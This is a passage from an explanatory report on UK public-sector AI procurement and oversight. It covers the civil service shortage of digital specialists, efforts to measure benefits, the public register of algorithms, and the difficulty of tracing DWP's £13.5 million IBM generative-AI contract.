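A shortage of skills is another obstacle. The government wants digital, data and cyber specialists to make up 10% of the civil service by 2030, up from about 5% in 2026. At its current size, the civil service would need about 26,000 more of them.

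In July 2026 Mian sent the PAC a list of measures, including apprenticeships, better pay for specialists and courses to retrain civil servants in data science. He also admitted "we do not have clear AI demand forecasts". The 10% target is therefore a broad goal for digital staff, and the government does not yet know how many AI specialists it needs.

An earlier letter from Mian shows why the target will be difficult to reach. The Government Digital Service can set standards and run training, but it does not control departments' hiring or pay, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). Limits on staff numbers can stop a department from hiring a permanent specialist even when it has the money, so it may use a more expensive contractor instead. Mian estimated that replacing contractors with permanent staff could save £105.5 million a year if departments adopted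 a new pay system, as 36 organisations had.

A department with few AI specialists will find it harder to test a supplier's claims, negotiate a good price or notice that a product is performing badly. It may also need to buy more consultancy, which would raise Tussell's total without indicating progress.

### Is anyone tracking the benefits?

In his March letter, Clifton-Brown asked how time savings would benefit the public, and whether the benefits would exceed the cost of licences, training, maintenance and security. He also complained that the government's digital roadmap, published in January 2026, was "short on detail" about how and when it would deliver the expected gains.

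The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee similarly found in June that the government lacked a detailed, measurable plan for its digital transformation, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the committee's report.

Mian's July letter partly answers this. DSIT has created a Digital Performance Framework to measure departments' technology and services consistently, and it reviews their progress every six months. It is publishing some government-wide figures first, and will publish more detailed data once that data is "sufficiently mature and consistent".

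Departments are signing contracts while the data is still being checked, though it is reasonable to check it before publication. They need to record how a service performs before they introduce AI, because that information is very hard to reconstruct later. For example, a council that doesn't know how long it took to answer letters in 2025 can't show that its new software made it faster in 2027.

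The National Audit Office (NAO) has so far responded mainly with advice. Its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), published in May, is for the committees that oversee risk inside public bodies. In *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, it promised to highlight good uses of AI and challenge poor value for money. Auditing a few large AI contracts would be a good start, since the NAO can see documents that outsiders cannot.

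### The public register of algorithms

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is the government's main way of telling the public which algorithms it uses. Departments fill in a standard form for each tool, and the government publishes these records in an online register.

Government departments have to take part, as do other central government bodies that deliver public services or deal directly with the public. They have to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting people, or that the public uses directly, such as a chatbot. There are exemptions, for example to protect national security. Councils, police forces and NHS trusts can publish records but generally don't have to.

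Each record has two parts. The first briefly explains in plain language what the tool does and why the organisation uses it. The second is more technical and covers the data, the role of human staff, the risks and what the organisation has done to reduce them. It also names any outside supplier and describes how the organisation bought the tool.

The PAC found only 33 records on the register in January 2025 and criticised the slow progress. The register has grown since then, but even a complete one would cover only part of the tracker. This is because TfL and Blackpool Council are outside the mandatory scheme, and because some systems, such as a weather-forecasting supercomputer or an assistant that helps an official write emails, do not make decisions about people.

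Someone whose benefit claim was delayed could use the register to find out whether an algorithm flagged the claim and whether a human checked it. But the register is not meant as a performance report, so it may not show whether the tool saved money or made better decisions than staff did before.

### Following one contract

IBM's £13.5 million contract with DWP is a good test of how far the public can track an AI purchase, because the contract is clearly about AI and the department runs services that millions of people use.

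1. **The award.** Piggott names the supplier, the department and the value, and describes the contract as delivering "GenAI Lighthouse Projects". GenAI means generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images.
2. **The tool.** This is already difficult, because "Lighthouse Projects" is the name of a programme and could cover several tools. IBM may have worked on A-cubed or Aigent, which the department dropped, or on something that staff now use every day. Piggott's description fits either possibility.
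3. **The register.** Records name suppliers, so a search for IBM could help. But a prototype that never affected the public would not need a record, and neither would many internal tools.
4. **The result.** To measure what the £13.5 million achieved, somebody would need to know which tools it paid for, how the service performed before and after, and how much DWP spent on its own staff.

A reader using only the tracker can't follow the trail past the second step. DWP could fix this fairly easily by naming each tool in the contract notice and adding the notice's reference number to any record in the register.

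It is also hard to start from a measured result and find the contract behind it. Copilot is the AI product with the most evidence behind it, but its licences are hard to find in the tracker. Consult and Extract have no main supplier because the government built them itself. The tools that the government has tested most openly are therefore largely missing from the list of contracts, and the largest contracts are for things that nobody would test in this way, such as a data centre that Hochtief has yet to build.

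NHS England can use the 2027 break clause to leave its Palantir contract. To decide whether to leave, it needs to know how many extra patients hospitals have treated because of the platform, and how many they could have treated with a cheaper alternative.
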